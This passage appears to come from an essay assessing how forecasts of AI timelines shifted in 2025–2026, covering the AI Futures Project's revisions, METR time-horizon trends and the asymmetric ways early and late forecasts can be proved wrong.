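| Spring 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons grew faster than expected |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods, based on coding uplift and revenue, gave similar dates |

The group's forecast dates moved later at the end of 2025 in large part because it corrected its own reasoning. The original model left out the fact that each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and Wiblin reports that including this moved the forecast dates one to two years later.

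AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the reversal a few months later. METR had released a larger set of tasks, and new models had continued the fast trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

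In a simplified calculation, the shorter doubling time mattered more than the lower requirement. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and doubles at a steady rate, and a working year has 2,000 hours. Lowering the requirement to one year brings the date forward by about nine months, and shortening the doubling time brings it forward by another sixteen. A difference of six weeks per doubling is hard to measure from a few models, but it adds up over eleven doublings. The group's full model, which lets growth speed up over time, moved Kokotajlo's date by about a year and a half.

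The group also pointed to the popularity of coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue within nine months of its release. Some researchers at AI companies whom the group respected were also still predicting that automated research would come soon. By August Kokotajlo was close to his original date again, and Mother Jones quotes him as saying in November that the intelligence explosion would come in 2027 "after all".

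### The 2025 swing in mood

Other people's forecasts moved in the same way. Wiblin describes how OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, made short timelines popular in early 2025, and how opinion shifted toward longer ones later that year. The Metaculus median for general AI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year, and in the second half of 2026 it was November 2030.

People had good reasons for the later dates. Many had hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code would also become good at messy tasks such as booking a flight, but they mostly didn't. More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from letting them reason for longer, and companies could not keep increasing that time without many more chips. AI was also changing workplaces much less than its demonstrations suggested.

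None of this showed that progress had slowed. The Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising about twice as fast as it had before April 2024. Thinking time also became much cheaper. OpenAI spent about $4,500 a question to pass the ARC-AGI-1 reasoning test in late 2024, and matched that performance a year later for $11 a question. Anthropic meanwhile trained models directly on long, independent tasks instead of waiting for mathematical skill to transfer to them.

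Wiblin recognized much of this at the time. In January 2026 he warned that AI companies had always found something new to scale up when one method ran out, and that he wasn't confident in the explanations for longer timelines. But he also said he would be "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027. Lifland and his colleagues came to expect that in November, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

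An earlier forecast, *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), made a similar mistake over a longer period. It put the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than 1–2%, partly because there had been no breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo in over two years. A few months later, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early ancestor of today's chatbots. The forecast runs until late 2028 and may still prove right, but two years without such a breakthrough were poor grounds for so much confidence.

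The same caution applies when the news points to shorter timelines. In November 2026, forecasters moved their dates years earlier after METR's report on one company. METR measured research speed much more directly than anyone did in 2025, but its evidence covered only about a year of faster progress.

### How much the record can show

Both records lean as they do partly because forecasts that are too low can be proved wrong sooner than forecasts that are too high. If someone predicts a score of 32% by the end of 2026, AI can exceed it in any month before then, but the forecast can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. By October Todd could count every 2026 forecast that AI had already passed, but the over-optimistic ones, perhaps including his own for revenue, could not yet be judged.

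Herbert Simon's forecast of strong AI by 1985 could be proved wrong in 1985, but a forecast of 2050 can't be proved too late until strong AI arrives. Any list of failed dates will therefore contain only early ones, however good the forecasters were. Confident predictions that strong AI would arrive within a decade or two have been wrong every time so far, but this doesn't establish whether today's dates are too early, because today's forecasters have working systems and measured trends that Simon lacked.

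People can check the reasoning behind a long forecast before its date arrives. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, estimated how much computing power it would take to match the brain and put transformative AI in the 2050s, a date she later moved earlier. A discussion on Astral Codex Ten gives two explanations for the late date. One is that she relied on the only available study of how fast algorithms improve, which gave far too low a figure. The other is that a date in the 2050s sounded respectable, and she would have adjusted another assumption to keep it if she'd had a better figure. The first is easier to support because she had no other study to use, but she did have other assumptions she could have changed.

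Todd's surprises also overlap, because the same few models raised the scores on mathematics and coding, lengthened the time horizons and brought in the revenue. Several missed forecasts may therefore come from the single mistake of expecting the faster progress since 2024 to fade. Todd has only 18 months of results and five formal forecasts of his own, so he can show that this mistake was common but not that people will keep making it.

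A long run of benchmark forecasts that proved too low would not show that forecasts of strong AI are too late. Someone who expected slow progress on FrontierMath may have been wrong about mathematics but right that AI would struggle to learn a job. The benchmark results weaken the argument for a late date that AI can't improve this fast, but not the argument that the tests leave out what matters.

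Forecasts that AI would have little effect on GDP and jobs by now were correct, but they were easy to make because they only required the economy to carry on as usual. People with short timelines made them too, so their success doesn't help decide between a forecast of strong AI in 2028 and one in 2050. It does count against Altman's suggestion that agents might transform companies' output in 2025.

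Overconfidence is common on every side of the debate. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. One question was how AI would rank against human entrants in a programming contest by 2027. The ranges were so narrow and so different from one another that, whatever the result, at most half could contain it, even though readers were free to answer "between 0 and 100%". Readers were overconfident on every other question too.
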